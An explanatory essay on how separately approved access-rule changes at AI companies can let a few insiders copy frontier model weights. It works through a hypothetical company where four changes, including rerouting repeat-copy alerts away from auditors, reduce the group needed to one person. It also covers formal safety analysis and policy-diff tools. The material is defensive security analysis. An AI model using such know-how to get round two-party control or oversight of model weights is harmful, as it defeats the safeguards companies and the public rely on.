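# How small, separately approved changes can concentrate access to frontier AI models

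## How access to frontier models is granted and changed

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Companies that build these models have rules about which employees may copy a model, study its inner workings, or use it with its safety features switched off. They edit these rules often, because teams reorganise and people find themselves blocked from doing their jobs. Most edits go through some form of approval. Even if a colleague approves every one, the edits might, over months or years, leave a few people able to act with a frontier model without anyone else's agreement.

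### Weights and safeguards

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces. They are stored in files, which take up a terabyte or more for the largest models. Nearly all the expense of making a model goes into producing its weights. In a report on protecting weights from theft, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is much cheaper. RAND estimated at the time that it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who obtains the weights needs only computers to run them on and knowledge of the model's architecture, which RAND thought a thief might work out from the weights.

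Most people who use a frontier model never have access to its weights. They send text to the developer's servers through an API, an interface that lets outside software use a service, and get the model's answer back. In an October 2023 post quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it shared the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft, and gave third parties access to its most capable models through an API.

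Many of the safeguards also run on the developer's servers. Besides training a model to refuse some requests, the developer filters out dangerous questions and answers and monitors accounts for signs of misuse. Staff sometimes need the model without these safeguards, for instance to measure what it could do if misused, so a developer may run an unfiltered version for chosen employees. These employees still use the model on the developer's machines, so the developer can log every question and withdraw access at any time. But someone who takes a copy of the weights can run it anywhere, retrain it until it refuses nothing, and keep it permanently. By 2024, RAND could cite at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly. RAND also considered unmonitored access a hazard, and advised against giving sufficiently capable models a separate API that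 bypasses the limits and monitoring.

### One request, from submission to expiry

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher who studies how a model stores facts needs to run her own code against its weights for two weeks.

Her account already belongs to a *group*, which is a list of accounts, in this case her team's. The company has given the group a *role*, a named bundle of permissions such as reading training logs and submitting jobs to the research computers. (Even at its most basic security level, RAND recommends a small number of predefined roles and only the permissions each person's work requires.) This role does not give her access to the weights, but it makes her *eligible* for a stronger role that would. Eligibility gives her a standing right to request the stronger role, without any of its permissions yet.

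The person seeking access files a request stating the model, the reason and the fourteen-day period, and proves her identity with a hardware key. Under *two-party control*, the request takes effect only when a second person approves it, and the system prevents her from approving it herself. RAND would add a review by security staff before any sensitive action, even if that causes delay.

Once the approval arrives, the system switches on the stronger role. Her *effective permission*, meaning what she can now do, depends on everything that applies to her account: the team's role, the temporary role, any rule that names her personally, and any *denials*. A denial is a rule that forbids an action, and in most systems it overrides any rule that allows the same action. Suppose one denial stops everybody in research from moving files off the research computers. In her second week she has to send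 a large results file to a colleague elsewhere, so the security team approves a three-day *exception*, which lifts the denial for her account alone.

The system logs everything a user does throughout their access. RAND asked for logs that accept new entries but allow no edits, so neither the user nor a friend who is an administrator can change the record afterwards.

On day fourteen the system removes the stronger role. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), recommends this pattern for administrators, called just-in-time access. It combines short-lived credentials tied to a specific ticket, automatic removal across all relevant systems, and a record of every use.

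Her eligibility lasts beyond the request, so she can ask again next month. The exception may last too, because if the person who wrote it left out the end date, it stays in force until somebody remembers to delete it. Many organisations run a periodic review, known as recertification, partly to catch such leftovers. In it, someone must confirm or remove each existing right.

### One change to the rules

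People had written the rules that governed the researcher's request. Software companies often keep such rules in text files, in the same version-control system as their program code, and change them the same way. RAND's list of sensitive interactions includes these configuration files, where they affect security, along with direct access to the weights.

Suppose the evaluations team, which tests models before release, keeps asking for one-off access to the interface that the researcher used. After the tenth ticket, an infrastructure engineer proposes making the whole team eligible. He edits one file, writes a two-sentence explanation and sends the change to the people responsible for that file. RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code. It called it critical that nobody can bypass this rule by forcing the change through, editing the files directly or exploiting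 a flaw in the tools.

The reviewer's screen shows something like this:

```
  role: run-code-on-weights
  eligible:
    - group: interpretability
+   - group: evaluations
  max_duration: 14 days
```

This is a *text diff*, which shows the lines of a policy file that a change adds or removes. The line with the plus sign is new, and the others are there for context. The reviewer also sees the engineer's name, his explanation, and perhaps a green tick from an automatic test that the file is well formed. She has to decide whether the evaluations team needs this interface, and it plainly does.

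The person approving a group's access cannot tell from the approval screen who is in the group, because the membership list is stored elsewhere. The group might have forty members, six of them contractors, and the team's manager might be able to add another without asking security. An *effective-permission diff* would list by name the forty people gaining permission to request to run code against the weights. To produce it, a program has to load all the groups, roles, exceptions and denials, then work out everyone's permissions with and without the change.

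The researcher's access ended automatically after fourteen days, but the new line has no end date. The fourteen days in the file limit each session, not how long people remain eligible. The line will therefore stand until somebody proposes removing it, and the forty people who benefit have little reason to do so.

### RAND's 2024 advice on people and copies

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted protective measures into five security levels by the strength of the attacker each is meant to stop. Limits on how many people have access begin at level three, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.

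At level two, researchers may copy the weights to other servers, provided that the security requirements cover each copy. At level three, the weights are stored in a small number of centrally managed places, and researchers cannot add more. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each new copy, for example for a new data centre, and the number of copies cannot exceed a limit fixed in advance. RAND would let no more than 20 people make copies. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own code on a machine that restricts how much data comes out.

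How well that last restriction protects a model depends heavily on how many people have access. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may take out 1 gigabyte a month, so one person would need about 83 years to steal a one-terabyte model. RAND suggested limiting the number of accounts with such a quota, for example to 50, which together would need 20 months. But compressed or partial weights can still work well, so RAND advised planning as if the weights were at most a tenth of their nominal size. Fifty accounts would then need two months, and a hundred would need one. A company could therefore halve the time a theft would take by approving fifty more people, even if the quota per person stayed the same. RAND's other example, a limit on total output of less than 1 percent of the weights per year, would not weaken as people joined.

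The experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people authorised to access model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure without a sharp cut, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. To ease the conflict, RAND proposed tighter interfaces, so that more people can work with a model while few can copy it. It conceded, though, that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings) gives full access to the weights and so fits none of these interfaces. A company that adopted the advice would have had to rebuild those tools or grant exceptions for them, which takes less work.

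RAND presented its levels as rough calibration from expert opinion, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime, so the difference between a cap of 20 and a cap of 30 means little. A short list of people with access gives thieves fewer people to bribe or impersonate, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who could stop a misuse from within by refusing to take part, which is one reason some people fear exclusive access by a few. Requiring several people to approve each copy reduces this risk, as long as the approvers are not the same few people who request the copies.

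### Compartments and insiders

The 2026 report shifts the focus from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. An employee can reveal one in a short conversation, so securing files is not enough to protect them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base their advice on the *compartment*, a body of information with its own list of authorised people. They follow one hypothetical request through every security level to show what a compartment does.

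Dr. Chen chooses training data and wants to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on that data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. From level two upwards, she gets an answer without getting the recipe. At level two, her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary. At level three, the compartments have code names, and a researcher with clearance writes a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques. The monitoring system raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. At level four, two people on the recipe's side must approve, and her copy of the summary carries a unique marker that would identify her if it leaked. At level five, she does not know who works on the recipe.

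Other measures concern insiders, who already have legitimate access. At level three, software builds a profile of each account's normal activity and flags departures from it. At level four, no one can open the most sensitive material alone, and people in powerful roles must take holidays and rotate duties, so that a stand-in has a chance to notice something odd. Like the 2024 caps, these measures rest on expert judgement, here from a 20-person workshop and eight interviews. They work better for insights than for weights, because a company can split its know-how among teams, but a single copy of the weights contains the whole model.

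The record-keeping carries over more easily. Each compartment has a list of named people, and every grant, revocation and temporary exception needs documented approval. The company regularly checks that the list matches what the computers and door locks allow. This check finds access that nobody approved, but it would pass a list that had doubled in a year through proper approvals, because the list would still match the access allowed. At level four, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also want independent assessors to test whether compartment boundaries can be "bypassed or eroded", for example through misconfigurations, hidden access paths and workflows that cross from one compartment to another. An assessor who found a wide but fully approved path would have to decide whether it was a fault.

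Suppose two engineers filed a single request to be able to copy the weights without anyone else's approval. Under RAND's rule for copies, the request would go to a senior executive, who would almost certainly refuse it. They might instead gain a group membership in March, an exception in June and a wider role in October, each for a sound reason and each approved by a different reviewer. Can a series of changes like these give a few people access that no single reviewer would have approved?

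## How separately reasonable changes add up

Suppose copying the model weights at an AI company takes three actions. One of six researchers submits a request. One of four people in security approves it, and the system doesn't let people approve their own requests. One of four release operators in infrastructure then starts the transfer. Nobody belongs to more than one of these groups, and three auditors receive an alert about every copy.

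The *smallest sufficient group* is the fewest people who together hold every power needed for an action. Here its three members are a researcher, an approver and an operator.

Over a year the company makes four changes. In spring, a transfer to a new data centre stalls overnight because every approver is asleep. Two of the release operators, Ana and Ben, already work nights, so the head of security makes them approvers too. In summer, Ana begins running urgent hardware tests that need a copy of the weights, and the research director lets her submit requests herself. Large transfers often fail partway and each retry needs a new approval, so in autumn the company stops requiring approval for repeat copies of the same model made within 30 days of an approved copy. The auditors then get too many alerts from the retries. In winter the head of audit sends the alerts about repeat copies to Ana and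 Ben instead, since they can tell a failed transfer from a suspicious one.

| Rules in force | Fewest people for a first copy | Fewest people for a repeat | Who hears about a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 3 | 3 | Three auditors |
| Night cover added | 2 | 2 | Three auditors |
| Urgent tests added | 2 | 2 | Three auditors |
| Repeats without approval added | 2 | 1 | Three auditors |
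| Alerts on repeats rerouted | 2 | 1 | Ana and Ben |

Night cover brings the number down to two because Ana can both approve a researcher's request and release the copy. No rule forbids this because nobody needed one while the groups did not overlap.

After the urgent-tests change, releasing a copy still takes two people, but Ana and Ben can now do it without anyone else. Ana can submit a request, Ben can approve it, and either of them can release the copy. Once repeats need no approval, Ana can request and release one alone. She does not need Ben for the first copy either, because she can wait for a researcher to make a routine one. After the winter change, no auditor receives an alert when she releases a repeat copy.

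### The same changes, one at a time

If the company had made only one of these changes to its original rules, the result would have looked harmless.

| Only change made | First copy | Repeat | Who must take part besides Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night cover | 2 | 2 | A researcher, to submit the request |
| Urgent tests | 2 | 2 | Someone in security, to approve |
| Repeats without approval | 3 | 2 | A researcher, to submit the request (and for a first copy, someone in security) |
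| Alerts on repeats rerouted | 3 | 3 | A researcher and someone in security |

Every row requires at least two people to act, including at least one person other than Ana and Ben. Each reviewer could have checked a change against the original rules and approved it in good conscience.

Two combinations of changes cause the problem. Night cover and urgent tests together let the pair make a first copy. Urgent tests and the repeat rule together let Ana make a repeat alone, even without night cover. Both combinations include the urgent-tests change, which added one name to one list and did not change the count when it took effect. If the company withdrew that change and kept the other three, every copy would again need a researcher.

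### How the changes combine

The original separation depended on the three groups having no members in common, but no rule required this. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, gives a similar example from purchasing. A firm wants at least three people involved in ordering goods, recording the invoice, checking the delivery and paying. Alice belongs to Warehouse and Finance, and Bob belongs to Accounting and Quality. Each membership is ordinary, but together Alice and Bob can do all four steps without a third person.

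Many access systems let a firm forbid anyone from holding two particular roles at once. The danger, though, comes from the permissions attached to those roles. Li and colleagues point out that a ban may stop working when the firm moves permissions between roles. If one role ends up with every permission a task needs, no ban on combining roles can prevent one person from doing that task alone.

Someone writing an exception can undo a protection they never considered. After the urgent-tests change, Ana held all three powers: request, approve and release. She still needed a second person only because she couldn't approve her own request. The repeat rule removed the approval step, so the ban on self-approval no longer applied. The rule's author was thinking about failed transfers, and the text of the change need not have mentioned the ban. *Security Analysis for Temporal Role Based Access Control*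 describes how policies that each look innocent in isolation can together produce a state that nobody wanted.

Wider eligibility has a similar delayed effect. Letting Ana submit requests mattered because of the other roles she held, or might later hold. The effect is harder to see when a company makes a whole group eligible. If the research director had made an "urgent testing" group eligible, and Ben had joined it the next month, he too could have made repeats alone, although nobody had edited the rules on copying. Li and Tripunitara note in *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control* that delegating such decisions makes a large system more flexible, but the organisation may lose some control over its own resources.

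Rerouting the alerts reduced outside oversight of copying, which is easy to overlook because nobody's powers changed. Three people outside infrastructure used to be told of every copy, and any of them could have asked what it was for. Now only Ana and Ben, who works beside her, are alerted when she makes a repeat copy. The log still records it, but nothing prompts anyone else to look. This matters because expecting questions the next morning can restrain someone who is able to act alone.

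### Measuring with the smallest sufficient group

Li and colleagues define the measure precisely. They list the permissions that a sensitive task needs and choose a number *k*. The rules are safe for that *k* if no *k* − 1 people together hold every permission on the list. The smallest sufficient group has *k* people, where *k* is the largest number for which the rules are safe.

Finding it is an instance of set cover, a well-known problem in which the goal is to pick the fewest of many overlapping sets that together contain everything on a list. Here each set is one person's permissions. Li and colleagues prove that checking such a limit is intractable in general, meaning that for large numbers every known method can take impractically long. For small *k*, however, the work grows only moderately with the number of people and roles, and hardly any company would want a limit high enough to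 make the check slow. At the invented company, where 14 people have some part in copying, a program would need to examine 14 individuals and 91 pairs.

Ana is already a sufficient group on her own under this definition after the urgent-tests change, because she holds all three permissions. The table gives two because it also accounts for the ban on approving one's own request. Security researchers distinguish *static* separation of duty, which limits the permissions people hold, from *dynamic* separation, which lets one person hold several but stops them using certain combinations on the same piece of work. Dynamic rules are more convenient for a small night shift, but deleting a single step could let one person act alone, so a company might want to know both numbers.

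Neither number covers changes over time. Li and colleagues describe a clerk who places an order, loses permission to order, and later gains permission to pay, which he uses to pay for the order he placed. He never holds both permissions at once, so a count on any given day would not reveal the problem. They suggest either clearing a person's unfinished work before removing a permission or keeping a history of who did what.

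A ban on using two conflicting roles in the same session is even weaker, because a person can use one role, log out, then log in again and finish the task with the other. Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of ban does not enforce separation of duty at all, although an American standard for role-based systems lists it as a form of separation of duty. Access that expires after an hour or a fortnight has the same weakness if one person can hold the roles in turn.

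The measure also treats any two people as equally independent. A researcher and an operator who barely know each other count as a group of two, and so do Ana and Ben, who share a shift and perhaps a manager. The group can also include people who don't know what is going on. If Ben approves whatever Ana submits because he trusts her, she can make a first copy without a willing accomplice. The number is therefore most useful with a list of the people in each smallest group.

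### Why a headcount misleads

The same 14 people had some part in copying the weights before the first change and after the fourth. A report on the number of people with access would have shown no change all year, and the total would have stayed below RAND's cap of 20.

Cutting the headcount can even strengthen the pair's control. Suppose that, after the four changes, a theft at another firm alarms the company. It removes three researchers, two people in security and the two other release operators, leaving seven people. The number of pairs who can make a first copy falls from 17 to nine, so the weights are safer from outsiders.

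But Ana and Ben are still one of the nine pairs, so they can make copies without their colleagues, and Ana can still make a repeat alone. They are also now the only release operators. Before the cut, a researcher and an approver could have gone to another operator, but now every copy has to go through Ana or Ben.

A small group is not always worse. If a company has one person in each of the three roles, its headcount and its smallest sufficient group are both three, so a copy needs everyone's agreement, though work stops whenever one of them is ill. The headcount mostly tracks how many people a thief could target, while the smallest sufficient group tracks how many of them must agree to a copy. The second number also matters when the thief is an outsider, who had to take over three accounts under the original rules but after the repeat rule needs only to take over Ana's and wait a little.

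### The safety question

Could the company have worked out in spring where its rules might lead? Computer scientists have studied a general version of this problem since the 1970s. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes access rights as a table with a row for each user and a column for each file. Users also have columns, because one user can hold rights over another. Each cell lists what the row's user may do to that file or user, such as read, write or own. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command first checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or removes users and files. For example, a command might let a file's owner give a friend permission to read it.

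The *safety question* is whether any sequence of permitted commands, starting from a given table, can add a particular right to a cell that did not have it. If no sequence can, the table is safe for that right. Harrison and colleagues counted a right as leaked even when the same command deletes it a moment later, because a program could have copied the file in between, and the same strict rule should apply to model weights.

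Harrison and colleagues proved that the question is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every possible set of commands and every starting table. Their proof uses access rights to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a strip of cells that each hold a symbol, a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time, and a finite list of instructions. In the proof, each user stands for one cell. A right that the user holds over itself records the cell's symbol, and another marks the head's position and the machine's state. Ownership links each user to the next, which keeps the cells in order.

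Each instruction of the machine then becomes a command that deletes a few rights and adds others. When the machine runs out of strip, a command creates a new user. The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. Mathematicians had known since the 1930s that no program can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. A program that answered every safety question could also determine this, so no such program can exist.

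The result has limited bearing on any one company. Harrison and colleagues stressed that a person might still prove a particular system safe, and that special methods might work for whole classes of systems. Their proof also needs an endless supply of new users, which no employer has. If commands cannot create anything, a program can always determine in principle whether a system is safe, but the number of possible tables grows so fast that this may take far too long. Fourteen people, each on or off three lists, already allow about 4.4 trillion arrangements.

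Harrison and Ruzzo showed in 1978 that the question stays undecidable even in systems that never delete anything, a result listed in Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. The accumulation of rights that administrators call *privilege creep* can therefore be as hard to predict as changes that also remove rights.

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two mistakes in the 1976 paper, one of them in a proof that several textbooks had reproduced. They also noticed an ambiguity in what it means for a right to appear where it did not exist "before". Harrison and colleagues' formal definition compares each table with the one just before it, so restoring a right that someone removed last week counts as a leak. Tripunitara and Li thought it more natural to compare with the starting table, much as a cumulative diff compares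 today's rules with a fixed baseline. They showed that whether a right can leak is undecidable under either definition.

### Models with an answer

Other researchers looked for simpler rules under which a program could always answer the question. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, remarked that people kept breaking into supposedly secure systems within hours, because simple rules can interact in very complicated ways. The *take-grant model*, which they helped to develop, has only four rules. It represents users and files as points, and rights as labelled arrows between them. A "take" right over Ben lets Ana acquire any right that he has, and a "grant" right over him lets her give him any right of her own. The other two rules create new points and remove rights.

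With rules this simple, a program can check whether Ana could obtain a right without trying every sequence. If the picture contains only users and all of them cooperate, she can obtain it whenever a chain of take and grant arrows connects her to somebody who has it. The arrows in the chain can point either way, because users can create new points and pass rights through them. The program only has to look for a chain, which takes time proportional to the size of the picture. When files stand between the users, the conditions are more complicated, but the test is just as fast.

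Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, then asked how many users must actively take part before a right can spread, a number he called the *conspiracy*. He worked out each user's reach, which is everything the user can take from or grant to, directly or along certain chains. The conspiracy depends on the fewest reaches needed to cover the path from someone who has the right to the person who wants it. If two neighbouring users can both take from the person between them but neither can grant that person anything, that person must also act, which raises the count by one.

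Conspiracy is similar to the smallest sufficient group, but it includes the power to change who holds which permissions. If one administrator at the invented company could edit all three lists without anyone's approval, she could make herself both a requester and a release operator. She would then need only one approver, so two people could have made a copy even under the original rules. A count based only on current permissions would have been three.

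Snyder also studied theft, in which someone obtains a right that none of its original holders agrees to pass on. This is essentially possible when the thief can get the "take" right over one of the holders. The holder may mistakenly help by granting some other right that completes the chain. The nearest equivalent in a company would be an innocent-looking permission to reset a colleague's login.

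Take-grant cannot directly express two-party control, because a single user can carry out each of its rules alone. Models closer to what companies use can express such limits, but they are harder to analyse. In *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, Jha, Li and colleagues found that safety-type questions about role-based systems are in general as hard as the 1976 problem without new users. In *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) examined a modern standard in which a user can reach a file if a path of memberships and permissions connects them. If the supply of users and files is finite and each command makes one change, a program can always answer the safety question, but the time needed can grow exponentially.

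Tan and colleagues found a faster method whose running time depends on how the restrictions in a system fit together. With 60 possible connections, it would have to examine about five billion combinations in the worst case, compared with a billion billion for a naive search. Rules that forbid one person to hold two roles, such as preparing paychecks and authorising them, force people to cooperate, but they also produce nearly the worst case and so make a system's future hard to compute.

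Li and Tripunitara call it a myth that safety is undecidable whenever users can hand out rights at their own discretion, and they give a reasonably fast method for deciding safety in one well-known scheme of this kind. For systems with no such method, *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes programs that search for leaks by educated guesswork. A thorough enough search will eventually find a leak if one exists, but it might never end if there is none, so failing to find a leak is weak evidence of safety.

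### When people approve each change

In the 1976 model, a command takes effect whenever its conditions hold, and nobody can refuse it. At the invented company, a manager approved each change and could have said no, so the safety question fits poorly. If the managers are assumed to approve anything, almost any right can leak, and the answer is "unsafe", which is not useful. Harrison and colleagues recommended removing "reliable" users before the test, meaning users who could pass on a right but are trusted by its owner not to. If all the company's managers were removed from the test on these grounds, the rules could never change and would appear safe.

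The managers in the example fit neither description. They were honest, but each judged one change at a time, and no single change looked bad enough to refuse. Human approval prevents a bad sequence of changes only if somebody would refuse one of them.

Li and colleagues describe an approach in which the company starts from rules that satisfy a written limit. Before making any change, it checks whether the resulting rules would still satisfy the limit, and drops the change if they would not. No sequence of changes, however long, can then break the limit. Undecidability is not an obstacle, because each check covers a single set of rules and doesn't require predicting later changes. Someone must update the list of required powers whenever the procedure changes. Otherwise, a program that still counted approval as necessary for a repeat would report that two people were needed when Ana could act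 alone.

Reviewers need not fully investigate every change. Solworth and Sloan proposed a design in which a change to ordinary permissions needs administrative approval only if it alters an existing security property. Particular groups may have to agree to such a change, and in some parts of the system nobody can approve a violation of a security property.

Both approaches need someone to write the limit down. *Beyond Separation of Duty* (Li, Wang and Tripunitara, 2005) treats the limit as a requirement that a team of at least *k* people perform the task as a whole, without mentioning individual steps. The invented company never had such a rule. It had three steps and three groups, and it needed three people only because of how it happened to staff them.

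A requirement of three people for every copy would have stopped night cover at once. The head of security would have had to find another solution or ask the company to accept two. A requirement of two people from different departments would have allowed night cover and stopped the urgent-tests change. But if Ana had asked for the urgent-tests change first, it would have passed, and the check would have stopped night cover instead. Which change fails depends partly on the order, so a refusal does not show that the latest request was less reasonable than the earlier ones. The rerouted alerts would have passed in any order, because they affect only who finds out about a copy. The company would have needed a separate rule to keep the auditors informed.

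## The view that careful review of each change is enough

The managers at the invented company reviewed every change, and there is a good case for doing so. Each change had one owner, one reason and one approver, so anyone who later wonders why Ana can submit requests knows whom to ask. The approver only had to judge whether one team needed one thing, which might take a few minutes. Speed matters because people usually ask for a change when they are stuck. In *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications*, Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues (2025) describe administrators who reconfigure access after the system has refused a legitimate request, often under heavy time pressure. If a review took a week, people might start sharing accounts instead.

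Single mistakes also do a lot of damage, without a gradual build-up of small changes. Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, list several errors in access rules, including one that exposed the records of more than 2 million Dow Jones customers and another that exposed 14 million Verizon accounts. At Capital One, a misconfigured policy gave a role broad access, so an attacker who took over that role could download whole stores of files. Capital One's policy is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether one edit or several produced it.

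On this view, careful reviewers fail mainly because they see the text of a change instead of its effects. In December 2021, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, edited the policy for its automated customer-support systems. In the simplified version that Eiers and colleagues analysed, the list of permitted actions on stored files grew from 24 to 47. Most of the new actions let the support systems look up settings, but GetObject, listed among many similar names, let them read the contents of customers' files, which AWS had not intended. After a bot published the change on the code-sharing site GitHub, several users raised concerns and AWS removed the action. A reviewer who had seen "support systems can now read customers' files" would probably have stopped the change earlier.

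### Computing the effect of a change

An effective-permission diff gives the reviewer that kind of sentence. A research department of three people is enough to show how a program computes one. Dana is a contractor in interpretability, Eli is an employee in evaluations, and Farah is a contractor in evaluations. Everyone in research may run code on a model and export the results, subject to one denial, which an engineer proposes to change:

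```
  allow  research:     run, export
- deny   evaluations:  export
+ deny   contractors:  export
```

The program first turns each version into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests that the version allows. Because denials override permissions, the two formulas are:

- old = research **and not** (evaluations **and** export)
- new = research **and not** (contractor **and** export)

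To find what the change newly allows, the program looks for requests that satisfy "new and not old". The old rules refuse only people outside research and exports by the evaluations team. The new rules still refuse people outside research and now refuse exports by contractors, so any newly allowed request must be an export by a non-contractor in evaluations, and only Eli fits that description. To find what the change takes away, the program looks for requests that satisfy "old and not new". These are exports by contractors outside evaluations, and the only such contractor is Dana.

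| Request | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dana runs code | Allowed | Allowed |
| Dana exports | Allowed | Refused |
| Eli runs code | Allowed | Allowed |
| Eli exports | Refused | Allowed |
| Farah runs code | Allowed | Allowed |
| Farah exports | Refused | Refused |

Both versions allow four of the six requests, so comparing totals would not reveal the change. If neither formula, "new and not old" or "old and not new", has a solution, the versions have the same effect even if their text differs. If only the first has a solution, the policy became looser, and if only the second does, it became tighter. Here both have solutions, so neither version is simply looser than the other.

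This last outcome is easy to overlook and can be common. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) asked GPT-4 to write policies from loose English descriptions. Most of the resulting policies allowed some requests that the intended policy refused, and refused others that the intended policy allowed.

A person can check six requests by hand, but real policies use wildcards, such as "every file whose name starts with *logs*", which cover more requests than anyone could list. The program therefore passes the formulas to a *solver*, which searches for values that make a formula true or proves that none exist.

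The answer can also change without any edit to the rules. If Dana becomes an employee next month, she can export again. *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2006) presents a framework for analysing rules when the facts they depend on can change in this way. A company that reviews only edits to its rules would miss such changes. To catch them, it would also have to compute a diff when someone's team or contract changes.

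### Counting the newly allowed requests

Eiers and colleagues measure how much looser a policy became by counting the solutions to "new and not old". The example above has one solution, Eli's export. When wildcards are involved, the count could be infinite, so the program sets a maximum length for names. It then builds a diagram in which each path from start to finish spells out one newly allowed request, and counts the paths.

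Counting the user IDs that a policy admits can show that a wildcard is too broad. An AWS customer asked on a forum how to restrict a store of files to certain users, and another user suggested a policy. Eiers and colleagues found that the policy would admit about 84 billion possible user IDs of up to 20 characters. After they removed one pattern that ended in a wildcard, it admitted two.

Counting allowed requests is less useful for the support policy, because the total was nearly as alarming after the fault was corrected as before. With names of up to 100 characters, the original rules allowed about 4 × 10^138 requests and the faulty ones about 2.2 × 10^205. After AWS removed GetObject, the count was still about 1.8 × 10^205. GetObject therefore accounted for about a fifth of the requests in the faulty version, while the intended additions alone had increased the original number by a factor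 of more than 10^66.

These totals cover every possible name. Eiers and colleagues point out that an organisation can restrict the count to its real files and users, which would give an AI developer much smaller and more useful numbers. But every request would still count equally. Permission to read a thousand old training logs would add a thousand to the count, while permission to copy the company's best model would add one. A reviewer therefore also needs the list of newly allowed actions, and someone has to mark which are dangerous.

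### Margrave

Programs that compute such diffs have existed for two decades. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented one called Margrave, intended to help organisations that have to change their rules but have no precise written requirements. An administrator who hurriedly blocks a leaking web page can see that the leak has stopped, but not what else changed.

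Their main example is a university's rules on grades, loosely based on Brown University's. Professors assign internal and final grades, and students receive final grades. The university then adds teaching assistants, and a careless administrator gives them the same rights as professors. Margrave compares the two versions and lists eight newly permitted kinds of request. Four involve final grades, which assistants were never meant to access, so an attentive reader would notice the error without having written a rule against it.

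The administrator fixes this and later lets professors' relatives take courses and receive grades. Every newly permitted request now concerns receiving grades, as intended. But some come from people who are also professors, because two professors can be married to each other, and these people could both assign and receive final grades. Fisler and colleagues only hope that a reader would work this out from the list. Checking the policy against a written rule that nobody may do both catches the mistake immediately, and Margrave can do this too. In Brown University's tutorial for the program, reading the list and checking rules reveal many of the same flaws.

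Margrave can also check claims about a change. A user can ask it to confirm that an edit did not change access to final grades, even if nobody has written requirements for the policy as a whole. An engineer who tells a reviewer that only the evaluations team gains permissions could attach that claim to the request, and the reviewer could use Margrave to check it. Margrave took about two seconds to load the policy of a working system for managing academic conferences, and two milliseconds to compare two versions of it.

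The raw output is harder to read because it consists of rows of ones and zeros. Fisler and colleagues conceded that it was not ready for ordinary users.

### Do effects help reviewers?

*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025), accepted for a 2026 software reliability conference, presents PolicySummarizer, a program meant to make the output readable, and reports a test of it on people. The program computes both halves of the diff and writes each as a pattern that matches exactly the affected files. In one example, a musician starts with a policy that blocks every download, then exempts certain songs and lyrics. The exact pattern for what the public can now download was more than 4,000 characters long. A language model shortened it to one line covering two kinds of file, and PolicySummarizer confirmed that the short version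 matched the long one.

The confirmation matters because language models can explain a policy fluently and still get it wrong. Vatsa and colleagues gave several models a policy and asked which of 20 requests it would allow. The best model, Grok 3, was right 68 percent of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Newer models may do much better, but a reviewer who relies on an unchecked explanation still cannot tell when it is wrong. PolicySummarizer therefore uses a language model only to shorten a result computed by other means. It measures how far the short and long patterns overlap, and shows the long one if the overlap is below a threshold the user sets.

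In the user study, 41 graduate students and software engineers compared two versions of a policy, first as raw text and then with PolicySummarizer. They had to list the files that had become accessible and those that had stopped being accessible. With the raw text, 18 participants correctly listed the newly accessible files and 16 correctly listed those no longer accessible. With PolicySummarizer, those numbers rose to 39 and 38. Participants also found the work less demanding with the tool, and 36 preferred it to the raw text.

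The correct answer to both questions was "none", because the two versions differed in wording but had the same effect. The study shows that raw text leads people to see changes that are not there, and that a computed diff mostly prevents this. It did not test whether reviewers overlook a real increase in access, which is the more dangerous mistake. Another task came closer to testing this by asking participants to list everything that a single policy allowed, where one broad rule was hidden among several narrow ones. With the raw text, 25 participants answered correctly, and with PolicySummarizer all 41 did.

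Everyone saw the raw text first, so practice might explain part of the gain. To estimate how much, Vatsa and colleagues used a question on which the program helped little. Half of those who first got it wrong corrected themselves at the second attempt. At that rate, the scores on added and removed files would have risen to about 29, rather than 39 and 38. The estimate assumes that practice helps equally on every question, but the gap is wide enough that most of the improvement probably came from the program.

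Participants also described the effect of only one change, and did not decide whether to approve it. The study therefore supports the claim that reviewers understand a change better when they see its effects. It provides no evidence on whether they would reject the right changes or notice what a long series of changes was leading to.

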